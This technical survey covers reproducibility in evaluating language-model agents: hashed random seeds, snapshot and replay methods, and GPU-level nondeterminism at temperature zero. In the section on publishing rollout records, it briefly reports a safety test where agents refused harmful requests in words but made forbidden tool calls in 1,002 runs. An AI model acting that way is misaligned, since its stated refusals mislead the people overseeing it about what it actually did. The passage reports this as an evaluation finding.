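Buffalo and colleagues recommend computing each draw directly from a description of the event:

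*u* = *f*(seed, event, time step, entity)

The function *f* is a hash or a similar formula that turns its inputs into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same inputs. Suppose it gives 0.12 for the supplier tool on day 1, 0.81 for the shop's demand on day 1 and 0.44 for its demand on day 2. Both agents now get 8 customers on day 1 and 4 on day 2, although Agent B never looks up the 0.12. Each number depends on the inputs to *f* rather than on a position in a stream, so an extra call doesn't shift later numbers.

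Two runs with the same random draws can still have different outcomes. Suppose agent A's prices lead to an average of 5 customers a day and agent B's lower prices to an average of 8. A simulator can turn the draw 0.81 into the smallest number of customers whose cumulative probability reaches 81%. Under a Poisson distribution, that is 7 customers for agent A and 10 for agent B. The draw is the same, so the difference comes from the price. With misaligned draws, agent B might get 0.12 instead and have only 5 customers, and its lower prices would seem to have reduced demand.

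The calculation takes very little time compared with a call to a language model. Buffalo and colleagues cite measurements in which one suitable generator, Philox, was about half as fast as the common Mersenne Twister, and another, Threefry, was about 5% faster.

*CrashGym* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in a simulation where an agent must choose between two ways of softening a market crash. For each random draw, the simulator hashes the seed with a namespace, the time step, the entity and the draw number. Each step uses exactly ten draws, eight of them for small traders who buy or sell at random. Each of these traders makes the same choice to buy or sell whichever measure the agent picks, but the measure changes the prices at which they trade. The simulator records every draw and recomputes it during verification.

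Designers still have to choose the description, or key, carefully. If the key leaves out the time step, the simulator reuses one draw for the whole episode. *MicroVerse* settles contested moves with a hash of the seed and the character. If the hash included nothing else, the same character would beat the same rival every time. Fights in *MicroVerse* use an ordinary seeded generator. If they all share one stream, an extra fight would change the outcome of later ones.

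A key must also exclude anything the agents have influenced. If the key for demand included the current price, every price change would also change the random draw, and runs with the same seed would no longer stay aligned. Price should affect demand only through the demand formula.

Buffalo and colleagues' example of a placebo vaccine suggests a check. A scripted agent runs an episode twice with the same seed, and the second run adds tool calls that have no effect on the world. If anything else changes, the extra calls have shifted the random draws. If nothing else changes, that is weaker evidence that the draws stay aligned, because a different action might still shift them.

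### Streams, jumps and slots

Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024) had earlier aligned draws in large disease models without hashing every event separately. Their paper, *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, concerns simulated people rather than language-model agents. The method has four parts:

1. Each kind of random decision, such as whether someone catches a disease or how long the illness lasts, has its own stream. The program hashes the decision's name and adds the result to the user's seed, so a decision that exists in two simulations starts from the same number in both.
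2. At time step *k*, the program returns every stream to its beginning and jumps it forward *k* times. One jump moves the generator as far as a very large number of draws would. The stream's position then depends only on the time step.
3. The program calls each stream at most once per time step and asks for a whole list of numbers.
4. Each person has a permanent slot, which is a place in that list. If people with slots 0, 5 and 21 fall ill on the same day, the program draws 22 numbers and uses the 1st, 6th and 22nd. Had the person in slot 5 stayed healthy, the other two would have received the same numbers as before.

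A newborn's slot must not depend on how many other births there have been, so the program draws it using a parent's slot. Two people can get the same slot and therefore the same random draws. A larger range of slots makes this rarer but leaves more draws unused. For events between two people, such as an infection, the program combines a number from each person into one.

Klein and colleagues compared this with a conventional program that used a single stream. Both programs used the same seeds in every scenario, so the comparison isolates the benefit of alignment. They then worked out how many fewer simulations the aligned program would need for the same standard error:

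| Outcome | Scenario | Reduction in simulations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Maternal deaths | treatment reaches 10% of mothers | 38-fold |
| Maternal deaths | treatment reaches 90% of mothers | 3-fold |
| Infections in an epidemic | vaccine reaches 5% of people | over 10-fold |
| Infections in an epidemic | vaccine reaches 90% of people | about 20% |
| HIV infections averted | 5 years after the start | 24-fold |
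| HIV infections averted | 20 years after the start | 2.3-fold |
| HIV infections averted | 50 years after the start | 1.4-fold |

Alignment also removed many results with the wrong sign. In the HIV example, which modelled a circumcision programme, many of the conventional runs showed the programme causing extra infections, but very few of the aligned runs did. Some of the extra infections in those few runs may be real effects within the model, since preventing one infection can alter a later chain of contacts.

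The savings are largest when the two scenarios differ little and have had little time to diverge, so they may be small for some comparisons of language-model agents. Two versions of one agent with a small change in the prompt may resemble the example of the vaccine that reaches 5% of people. Two different models running a shop for half a year probably resemble the later rows of the HIV example, because their decisions soon affect nearly everything in the simulated world. Developers may also have to rebuild an existing simulator to use the method, and everyone who changes the code afterwards must avoid ordinary calls for a random number.

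### Hashed seeds in CostBench

*CostBench* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses hashed seeds to set tool costs. Agents plan parts of a trip and must find the cheapest sequence of tools. A basic tool carries out one step, and a composite tool carries out several in one call. For each tool, the program hashes a global seed, the user's query and the tool's name, and uses the result to draw a cost. Basic tools cost between 15 and 25 units. A composite tool costs the sum of its parts plus a small random amount that averages zero.

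All the direct routes to the goal therefore have the same expected cost, and only the random amounts determine which is cheapest. If the program drew costs from a shared stream during the run, an extra call could change the correct answer. Hashed seeds give every agent the same prices for the same query and still vary prices between queries.

CostBench can also disrupt an episode by changing the costs, changing the user's preferences, removing composite tools, or making a tool fail. The program plans these events in advance and gives each its own seed, 100 higher than the last. However, the tool that fails is one the agent has just tried to call, so it depends on the agent's actions. The first disruption comes at the same step for every agent, but later ones may come at different steps, because after each disruption the program recalculates the shortest path to the goal from the agent's current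 position and uses its length to time the next one.

Qian and colleagues argue that this is still fair because agents that follow the optimal route all meet the same disruptions, and an agent that has left the route has already failed the exact-match test, which requires the same sequence of calls as the optimal one. This argument works for exact match but not for edit distance, which counts how many calls separate the agent's route from the optimal one and can keep growing after the first mistake. Qian and colleagues reply that the two metrics lead to similar conclusions about the models, but their evidence comes from episodes without disruptions.

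### One world seed and five agent seeds

*MC-EvoBench* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether Minecraft agents benefit from earlier experience, and it seeds the world and the agent separately. The agent seed sets the random generators in the agent's software. All the paired tests use world seed 31, and each condition has five runs with agent seeds 5100 to 5104. The records store the two seeds in separate fields.

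In the easiest test, the agent collects acacia wood and turns it into planks. Without earlier experience, it completed 0%, 50%, 50%, 100% and 0% of the two stages in its five runs. After practice on birch wood, it completed 0%, 100%, 0%, 0% and 100%. Both sets average 40%. Every run used the same world seed, so differences between worlds cannot explain the spread. The runs also cannot show how the agent would do in another world, and Song and colleagues limit their conclusions accordingly.

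The study also paired runs by agent seed, but this seems to have cancelled little of the luck. Across its three tests, the correlations between scores with and without related experience are −0.33, 0.56 and −0.41. Five pairs are too few to distinguish any of these from zero, but a weak correlation would be unsurprising, because stored experience changes the agent's plans and later random draws then apply to different choices. The plans also come from a GPT model, whose sampling the agent seed does not control. A shared agent seed is therefore much less effective than a shared world seed at giving two agents the same luck.

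The experiments in *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) use one seed, 42, for the agent, the simulated user and the program that branches their conversations. A single seed is easy to record, but changing it reseeds all three at once, so it is impossible to tell which of them caused a difference in the results.

### Events that only one agent causes

Some events in one run have no counterpart in the other. If only agent A opens a second stall at the railway station, its run uses random draws for the station's customers that agent B's run never uses. Buffalo and colleagues give the example of a vaccine that saves someone who later has children. The chance events in those children's lives cannot occur in the simulation where the parent died.

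Keyed draws at least keep such events from disturbing the rest of the world, as long as the names in the keys are stable. If a program numbers its customers in order of arrival across the whole town, the station's customers change the numbers of everyone who comes later, and those later customers' draws no longer match between the runs. Buffalo and colleagues solve this for births by deriving a child's identifier from the parent's and the birth order. A shop simulator could likewise identify a customer by stall, day and place in the queue.

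The luck at the station still does not cancel out of the comparison, because it is a consequence of opening the stall. Only more episodes can average it out. The same is true of CostBench's failing tool, which depends on the agent's own call, and of the rival firms' messages in CoffeeBench, since no key can make two different negotiations the same event.

### When the same luck is the right comparison

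Aligned draws are useful for asking which decision would have been better in the same circumstances. They affect how precisely a given number of episodes can measure the difference between agents, but not an agent's average score over many seeds. They also preserve differences in exposure to risk. An agent that relies on an unreliable tool will still encounter more failures than one that avoids it, and its score should reflect that.

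The designer partly decides which circumstances count as the same. Buffalo and colleagues imagine a patient with a scheduled examination. In one simulation a certain nurse carries it out, and in the other a colleague does because that nurse is absent. If the key consists of the patient and the appointment, infection depends on the same draw in both simulations. The draws differ if the key consists of the patient and the nurse. Using the appointment makes sense when the simulation already accounts for every relevant difference between the nurses. Otherwise, some of the randomness may be specific to a particular patient and nurse, and the two examinations are not the same event.

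Unreliable tools raise a similar choice. If the key contains only the tool and the day, a failure lasts all day, so an agent does better to move on than to retry. If the key also contains the attempt number, each retry has a fresh chance of success, so retrying can help. In both designs, agents that make the same numbered attempt with the same tool on the same day get the same result.

Sometimes two runs should have different draws. CrashGym lets an agent run experiments on a laboratory copy of the market before it chooses a measure, then scores the choice on another copy with different seeds. If both copies had the same draws, the agent could pick whatever happened to work in that one sequence of trades. Within the scored copy, Lu and colleagues run both measures on the same draws so that they can calculate exactly how much the agent lost by its choice.

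Even then, results vary between markets. For Luna, the only model with a complete record in the main study, access to the laboratory reduced the average loss from 8.9 to 3.8 units over 24 simulated markets, with a 95% interval for the reduction of 1.0 to 9.5. Each loss is exact for its own draws, so most of the interval's width comes from differences between markets, and narrowing it would take more markets.

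## Saving, restoring and replaying an episode

An evaluator with a program and a seed can restart an episode from the beginning, but the events they want to study may come much later. Suppose an agent runs a shop for 180 days and makes its decisive mistake on day 120. A developer may want to return to the start of that day to watch the failure again or to test whether a different action would have prevented it. An evaluator with a limited budget may want to try several continuations without rerunning the first 119 days each time.

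Rerunning the whole episode is an unreliable way to reproduce a failure, because the agent may not make the same mistake. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, collected 536 failed runs in which several language-model agents worked together on web tasks. When they reran each one from the start, the same failure recurred in 68.0% of attempts. When they fed the system its recorded history up to a chosen point and then let it continue, the figure rose to 80.8%. It stayed below 100% because the models still generated everything after that point.

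### Three ways back

The most direct way to return to an earlier point in an episode is to load a snapshot, a saved copy of the state. The harness can also re-execute the recorded actions in a fresh copy of the environment, without calling the model. Or it can return the recorded answer each time the agent's software calls the model or a tool, without running either.

Re-execution works well in a deterministic world. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, used it to rebuild 708 intermediate points in software-repair tasks. In 707 of them, every command returned the same success or error code as in the recording, although matching codes do not prove that every file matched. But re-execution is slow. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, measured 14.2 seconds for one restoration, about half of it spent repeating earlier actions. Re-execution also needs a clean starting point. *Belayer*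 (2026), a system that recovers from crashes during agent training, avoids re-execution after a failure because an interrupted action may already have taken effect and would then happen twice.

Recorded answers take little compute to replay and suit tests of a specific repair. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is asked to trade about $1,000 of stock, mistakes the amount for a number of shares, and sells about $190,000 worth. To test a safeguard, the developer supplies the model's recorded order and runs the repaired trading tool live. If the tool's answer also came from the recording, the test would show the unsafe sale whether or not the safeguard existed. But recorded answers don't restore the environment's original state, so a live tool that reads a clock or a database may get today's values instead of the original ones.

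### What a snapshot must hold

A complete snapshot includes everything that can affect what happens next:

| Part of the state | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Files and databases | The agent continues in a different world |
| Memory of running programs | Programs lose their work, or rely on files that have since changed |
| Caches | Programs keep reading old data |
| Clocks and scheduled events | Deliveries arrive and logins expire at the wrong time |
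| Credentials | A valid login fails, or a cancelled one works again |
| Position of every random stream | Later chance events differ from the original ones |
| History and notes of the agent and any simulated user | They forget what happened, or remember events that the restored world has undone |

All these parts have to come from the same moment. Dong and colleagues point out that if an evaluator restores only the files, a running program may still hold in memory contents that no longer exist on disk. *SPROUT* (2026), a training method for software-engineering agents, avoids this problem by forbidding background processes. No program that the agent started is still running at the end of a turn, so saving the files and the matching conversation is enough. The drawback is that the agent can't keep a server or an interactive program running between turns.

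Restoring a saved state can fail silently when a program caches its data. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, found this in AppWorld, a simulated world of everyday apps in which coding agents do errands. The program kept its databases in memory, so copying the saved files back had no effect and raised no error. Pakhomov and Nijkamp noticed the failure only because they checked the restored contents.

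Whether to restore old credentials depends on the purpose of the restoration. When *Agent libOS* (2026), a software layer that controls agents' permissions, starts a new process from a saved one, it drops any permission that has since expired or been revoked. That is sensible for an agent with access to real accounts, but an evaluator who wants to repeat a simulated day needs the simulated logins as they were that day. In either case, restoring a snapshot cannot undo an action outside the environment, such as an email to a real person.

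### Clones that agree and are still wrong

The position of the random stream is easy to leave out of a snapshot because the seed seems to cover it. Suppose an evaluator saves the bold agent's water shop after the first day of seed 7, recording its cash, stock and pending order but not the stream's position. The original run continues with 1 and then 8 customers. If the evaluator loads the snapshot into a new process started with seed 7, the generator starts from the beginning, and the remaining days bring 6 customers and then 1. The shop ends with 48 coins instead of 56. Five clones restored this way all end with 48, so comparing them with one another doesn't reveal the error.

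Pakhomov and Nijkamp measured this fault in AgentCE-Bench, an environment where tool calls can fail at random. They took snapshots at 24 points and continued from each with a fixed program that knew the right answers and retried failed calls. No language model took part, so any difference had to come from the environment. The snapshots had identical hashes (fingerprints of their data). The table shows how many of the 24 continuations differed from the live run:

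| How the evaluators returned to the saved point | 5% tool-failure rate | 20% tool-failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded the snapshot into a process with the same seed | 9 | 20 |
| Re-executed the recorded actions from the start | 0 | 0 |
| Loaded the snapshot and restored the stream position | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, five clones of each snapshot agreed with one another at all 24 points, at both failure rates, because they had all started from the same wrong position. Pakhomov and Nijkamp estimate that unrelated random draws would have caused differences in about 45% and 84% of cases. The observed shares were 38% and 83%, so using the same seed without the right position was hardly better than using no common seed.

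The hashes missed the fault because a hash covers only what the snapshot contains. They did catch all 45 changes that Pakhomov and Nijkamp made to single fields inside snapshots. A reliable check must compare the clones with something outside the set, such as the live run or a state rebuilt by re-executing the actions.

The final grades did not change in any condition. The program could try each call up to ten times, so an extra failure led to a few more calls but did not make it fail the task. An evaluator who compared only grades would have missed the fault in the snapshots. The experiment does not show how much the fault matters in practice, since a language model might respond to an extra failure by changing its whole plan.

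How to restore the random stream also depends on the kind of reproducibility the evaluator needs. An evaluator who wants to repeat a run exactly must restore the stream's original position. For estimating a score, the restored world only has to produce chance events with the right probabilities, and each clone should get different random draws, because five continuations with the same draws give only one sample of the environment's randomness. Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that researchers publish a measured agreement rate suited to the purpose, which they call a replay certificate.

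### What counts as a successful replay

The two replay rates that Liu and Lu found, with and without constantly resetting the generator, depend strongly on what has to match for a replay to count as successful. They replayed all 71 failed runs in an archive of AppWorld runs by a 2024 version of GPT-4o, executing the recorded code without a model. They repeated both versions of each replay in a second fresh process.

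| What had to match | Declared seed alone | Reset before each interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Verdict | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

The gap is 26 runs under the strictest rule, 4 when printed output is ignored, and zero when only the verdict counts. One run was too slow to finish, so its final state is unknown.

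If the printed output matches, an agent would have read the same text at every step. Under the declared seed, 25 runs failed this test only because their login tokens, the strings that prove a user has logged in, had different expiry times and therefore different text. When Liu and Lu let the recorded code continue, 24 of the 25 reached the same databases and verdicts as before, and the exception was the slow run. It would still be wrong to ignore such differences in a test with a live agent, because the agent might react to them.

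If the database changes match, the stored data ended up the same. Four runs under the declared seed failed this comparison even though their output and verdicts matched, because their phone data differed, including the password reset codes. A matching verdict shows much less, because Liu and Lu compared only the overall result and the number of tests passed. A run could fail a different test from the original and still count as a match.

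Even the strictest rule leaves some state unchecked. In one case, both replays passed it and had identical database contents. Liu and Lu then sent the same password-reset request in each. The printed responses matched, but the stored data now differed because the replays' random number generators had reached different positions. When they gave both generators the same seed just before the request, the difference disappeared.

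The result also depends on when the databases are compared. Liu and Lu compared them before grading. Comparing them afterwards would have lowered the strict counts from 42 to 35 and from 68 to 58, because the grader had switched the program to another set of databases and the comparison would have read the wrong ones.

### Why constant resetting is no cure

Resetting the generator before every step is simple, but it makes each step repeat the same random draws. In the water shop, resetting to seed 7 each morning would produce six customers every day. A tool that failed on its first draw would fail on every retry.

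Liu and Lu found a subtler consequence in AppWorld, where each login token depends on the simulated time and a randomly drawn expiry. One recorded run logged in 20 times. It received 20 different tokens under the declared seed, but the same token every time with constant resets. Liu and Lu then added a short program that logged out and tried to use the first token. Under the declared seed, the token still worked and the program created a playlist. With resets, logging out revoked the only token, so AppWorld refused the request. When they made both versions use the shared token, AppWorld refused the request in both.

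The archived log for this run also contains only one token, so the original software may well have made the same resets, which is a reason to use them for this archive. If a simulation originally let its stream continue, resetting it would produce a different world from the recorded one. Saving the stream's position, or computing each draw from its own event as Buffalo and colleagues recommend, avoids this problem.

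### Testing a changed action

Once an evaluator can return to a decision, it is tempting to change the action, watch the agent succeed and conclude that the old action caused the failure. The agent might have succeeded on a second try anyway. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, therefore add a placebo. They re-execute a failed run up to the chosen step and check that every observation matches the recording byte for byte. Then they replace one action and let the same agent finish the task five times. They also return to the same step with the original action and let the agent finish five more times. The score is a difference:

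repair = success rate after the new action − success rate after the original action

If four of five continuations succeed with the new action and one of five succeeds with the old one, the repair raises the success rate by 60 percentage points, from 20% to 80%.

Canale and Soulis used this score to test how well 13 models could diagnose 62 failures in a simulated retailer's back office. The best, Grok 4.7, gained 51.3 points on average with a single changed action per run. This is good evidence that many failures in long runs can be fixed by changing one action. The results are only weak evidence of which model diagnoses best, since none of the 78 pairwise differences between models remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

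Luan and colleagues found that up to three full reruns without guidance repaired 6.9% of their failures, while one intervention at a suspicious step repaired 20.2%. Part of the 20.2% may be luck because, as Canale and Soulis note, none of the earlier replay studies reported a paired placebo at the same step.

The same comparison can provide a training signal. In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) restore a search agent's tools to their state at a saved decision, run both the chosen action and an alternative, and use the difference in final score to judge the decision. Both runs use the same random draws where possible. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several linked facts, the trained agent gave a correct and fully supported answer 56.7% of the time. A baseline with the same access to replays scored 4.2 points lower.

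All these methods rerun the episode from the change onward. Editing one step and taking the rest from existing logs takes less computation, but the logged steps were recorded without the change. Gonuguntla tested this approach by handing software-repair runs from one model to another partway through. After an early switch, only 3% to 8% of the remaining recorded steps still applied before the new run diverged from the old one. In forks that kept the same model, 27% or 74% still applied, depending on the model, so the switch did not cause all of the loss.

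Gonuguntla also used the second model's own log to predict the outcome of each switch. The prediction was wrong in all five cases where either the log or the real continuation ended in success. Five cases are few, and the models solved at most 3% of the tasks, but the errors went in both directions. Three continuations succeeded when failure was predicted, and two failed when success was predicted.

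### Branching to save money

Snapshots are practical for large numbers of branches only if copying is fast. Recent systems use copy-on-write, in which clones share the saved memory and files until one changes something, and then the system copies only the changed part. Dong and colleagues use this method to restore a saved state in an average of 1.86 milliseconds, compared with 14.2 seconds for copying files and repeating actions. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cuts the time to clone a running chip-design program from 86.5 seconds to about one second.

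The larger saving is often in the text that the model no longer has to generate. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, from IBM Research, applies branching to τ-bench, a test in which an agent serves a simulated customer. The method, DIVERT, works as follows:

1. The harness runs some full conversations and saves a snapshot before each customer message.
2. A language model picks the message whose replacement would probably change the agent's behavior most.
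3. The model writes three alternatives that keep the customer's goal, and the program selects the one least similar to the original.
4. The harness restores the snapshot, inserts the new message and lets the conversation continue.

On the airline tasks, the agent generated 19.6% fewer tokens (pieces of text) per conversation. Across three domains, eight full conversations and four branches per task exposed 16.2 failures per 100,000 agent tokens, compared with 13.6 for twelve full conversations. The average number of tasks with at least one failure rose only from 78 to 81. When the harness branched without the specially written messages, that number fell to 75, although failures per token still rose. Reusing beginnings therefore saves tokens but finds failures in fewer tasks unless the harness also adds the new messages.

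DIVERT's snapshots contain the conversation, the tools' database, the states of the agent and customer, and the original random seed. The published list of contents does not mention the position in the random-number stream. Leaving it out may matter little in DIVERT, where most of the randomness comes from the two language models, but in an environment with random tool failures it could cause the fault that Pakhomov and Nijkamp measured.

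The failure counts do not estimate how often the agent would fail in ordinary use, because DIVERT selects both the moment and the message to provoke a change. Even without that selection, branches inherit whatever went right or wrong before the snapshot. Suppose an agent fails an identity check in three of ten conversations but never fails after passing it. Ten branches from a point after a successful check would all succeed, though the true success rate is 70%. Branching is a good way to find failures, but estimating a success rate requires full episodes or a design that corrects for where the branches begin.

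### Publishing the record behind the score

A snapshot is useful only to someone with the software to load it. A written record of the episode can still be read after that software is gone, or after the provider has withdrawn the model, as happened during Sarkar's study. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) argues that researchers should publish such records rather than scores alone (a "rollout" is one pass through an episode). The proposed package contains the task, the agent's actions, the environment's responses, timing, errors, the rule used to score the record, and a list of what that rule left out.

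The last item is often left out. Masters and colleagues examined 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating models and found none that reported the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs beside the main score. How these runs are counted can affect a comparison. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, one agent submitted no solution for 50 of 500 tasks and another for 4. The gap between their scores is 15.6 percentage points if missing solutions count as failures and 13.3 if they are excluded.

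Applying other scoring rules to the same outputs produced larger shifts. On MLE-Bench, which uses machine-learning competitions, 34.2% of submissions passed when they had to beat the median competitor, but only 13.3% of the same submissions passed when they had to earn a gold medal. Both figures are valid because the rules measure different achievements, but a reader can't interpret a "pass rate" without knowing which rule was used. On τ-bench, changing the grader reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The choice of rule usually mattered less on simpler tests. Scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, changed by only 0.6 points.

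Researchers can also use old records to answer new questions without running the agents again. In one released safety test, 4,855 agent responses were judged safe on the basis of their text. Masters and colleagues checked the tool calls in the same records and found that 1,002 of those runs (20.6%) included a forbidden call. In almost all of the 1,002, the agent had refused the harmful request in words. Masters and colleagues chose their examples from the minority of public releases with enough detail, so the examples show that such findings are possible, but not how often a record would yield one.

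Full records can expose passwords and personal data. Chawla and Koul's recorder removes secrets before it stores anything, and publishers can state in a rollout card which fields they withheld and why. Redaction can make later analysis harder, since a withheld field may be the one needed to explain a failure. The rollout card format also cannot prevent publishers from choosing which runs to release.

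## Why the same model acts differently on identical input

Even when an evaluator restores an episode exactly, including the position of every random stream in the environment, the model may respond differently to the same text. Some of this variation comes from randomly sampling each token. The rest comes from rounding errors, which remain when the evaluator turns sampling off.

### Sampling and temperature

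A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and selects one token. That token joins the text, and the model scores the whole vocabulary again. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give the usual formula for the probability of token *i*:

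*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

Here *z*ᵢ is the token's score and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how evenly the probability spreads over the candidates. Their example is a customer-service agent that has received a refund request. To keep the arithmetic short, its vocabulary has only four tokens, each of which stands for an action:

| Next action | Score | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 |
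|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

To sample a token, the software lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and draws a pseudorandom number to select a segment. At temperature 1, a draw of 0.70 falls beyond the first 63.7% of the line, so the agent escalates the case. At temperature 0.5, the same draw makes it look up the order. A different token may change only the phrasing of a chat reply, but it can change which tool an agent runs, and the tool's output then becomes part of the model's next input.

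Many systems also drop unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-*k* sampling keeps the *k* most likely tokens, and top-*p* sampling keeps the fewest tokens, starting from the most likely, whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. With a top-*p* of 0.8 and a temperature of 1, the refund agent could look up the order or escalate the case but could never deny the request.

An agent seed fixes the sequence of random draws, so if the probabilities are also the same, the agent writes the same text. At temperature 0, the sampling formula would require division by zero, so software usually takes the highest-scoring token every time instead, which is called greedy decoding. Greedy decoding uses no random numbers, and people often assume that it gives the same output every time.

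### Why temperature 0 is not enough

In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He asked the open model Qwen3-235B about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. They first diverged at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

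The explanation begins with rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1230, 4 and 4. If it works from left to right, 1230 + 4 gives 1234, which it rounds to 1230. Adding the second 4 gives 1234 again, so the total is still 1230. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1230 + 8 gives 1238, which it rounds to 1240. Such low precision is realistic, since bfloat16, a common number format for running language models, has a precision of between two and three decimal digits.

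The order of addition depends on how busy the server is. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch because its graphics chips (GPUs) work more efficiently that way. Each request involves many long sums, and a large batch has enough of them for every core of the chip to compute whole sums by itself. If the batch is too small to keep every core busy, the program may split a long sum among several cores and combine their partial totals, which changes how the additions are grouped. A user's scores can therefore shift slightly depending on how many other users the server is handling, even though those users' text never enters the calculation.

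A common alternative explanation is that the cores finish in an unpredictable order. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give this as part of the cause in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. Thinking Machines Lab quotes their explanation and disputes it with a test in which a GPU multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times and got identical results every time. A server would also give the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests again. But a user cannot see or control the other requests, so the output varies unpredictably from the user's side.

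A tiny shift in the scores changes the text only if two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the same model answered the same question twice at temperature 0. In one run, it gave the next token "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the answers continued with different words.

Near-ties are also sensitive for a mathematical reason. If a token's score changes by a small amount *δ*, its probability changes by about *p*(1 − *p*)*δ*/*T*. At temperature 1, a change of 0.1 in the score moves a probability of 50% by 2.5 percentage points, but a probability of 99% by only 0.1 points. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found this pattern in four models, where the noise in the scores was about the same size everywhere but noticeably affected only tokens with middling probabilities.

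Once one token differs between two runs, the model is continuing a different text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) sent 350 requests to a small Llama model one at a time, then again under normal traffic. Most answers matched the originals for hundreds of tokens, but hardly matched after the first difference. Some of that mismatch comes from comparing token by token, since one extra word shifts everything after it even if the meaning stays the same.

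A fixed seed doesn't remove the problem at higher temperatures. It keeps the random draws the same, but rounding can still move the boundaries between tokens on the line. Suppose the refund agent's draw is 0.6365. The agent looks up the order if that action has a probability of 63.7%, but escalates the case if rounding has lowered the probability to 63.6%.

### Three remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Horace He rewrote the GPU programs, called kernels, for the three operations that involve long sums. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The new kernels were slower. A server took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers from an 8-billion-parameter model with its ordinary kernels, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds after an improvement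 to one kernel.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, adopted this approach. Gond and colleagues later tested it on eight workloads and found that the server produced 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second. The slowdown also affects users who don't need repeatable output. In one test, 11 simultaneous requests ran at a combined 931 tokens per second. When one of them needed repeatable output, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the rate fell to 415.

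Yuan and colleagues instead tried higher precision, using 32-bit numbers (FP32), whose rounding errors are so small that they rarely flip a near-tie. They ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. One of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, reasons at length before it answers. On 500 mathematics problems, more than 90% of its answers diverged somewhere across the 12 combinations with bfloat16, but only 2.2% did with FP32.

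The effect on scores could be large. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the standard deviation of the same model's accuracy across the 12 combinations was 9.15 percentage points in bfloat16 and zero in FP32. This case is extreme because the test has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. The other three models had standard deviations of 1.7 to 4.6 points on the same test, and no model's standard deviation exceeded 1.6 points on the 500 problems.

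FP32 needs twice the memory and twice the time of bfloat16. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose LayerCast, which stores the model in 16-bit numbers and converts each part to 32 bits just before using it. LayerCast needs 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept the share of diverging answers below 3.4%. Higher precision makes differences rare but cannot rule them out. It also helps when the hardware changes, whereas a calculation that repeats exactly on one GPU may give a slightly different result on another GPU model or with newer software.

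The third remedy, LLM-42, leaves the ordinary kernels in place and checks their output afterwards:

1. The server generates tokens at full speed in ordinary batches.
2. Before it releases them to the user, it computes a group of them again, typically 32 to 64 at a time. This second calculation always has the same size, so its additions always happen in the same order.
3. If the two versions agree, the server releases the tokens. If they differ, it keeps the tokens before the first difference, takes the next one from the second calculation, and continues from there.

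The server also replaces its stored intermediate results with those from the second calculation. Otherwise, small differences in the stored results could change a later token even if every token so far had matched.

Checking is fast because the server can process many known tokens at once, while it has to generate new ones in sequence. In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 ran at 911 tokens per second, within 3% of full speed. Even when every request needed repeatable output, it was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of the eight workloads and 6% slower on the other. Gond and colleagues tested only one small model, so the speed gains may differ for the much larger models behind current agents.

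### Seeds on hosted models

All three remedies require control of the server, which many evaluators lack because they rent their models from a provider. Some providers accept a seed with each request. Repeating the seed requests the same random draws, but it does not fix the batch, the type of chip or the version of the model. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised only "mostly consistent" output for a repeated seed in its 2024 documentation. OpenAI also returned a code, the system fingerprint, to help users notice changes in the system behind the model. If the fingerprint changes between two runs, they may not be comparable, but even requests with the same fingerprint can still land in batches of different sizes.

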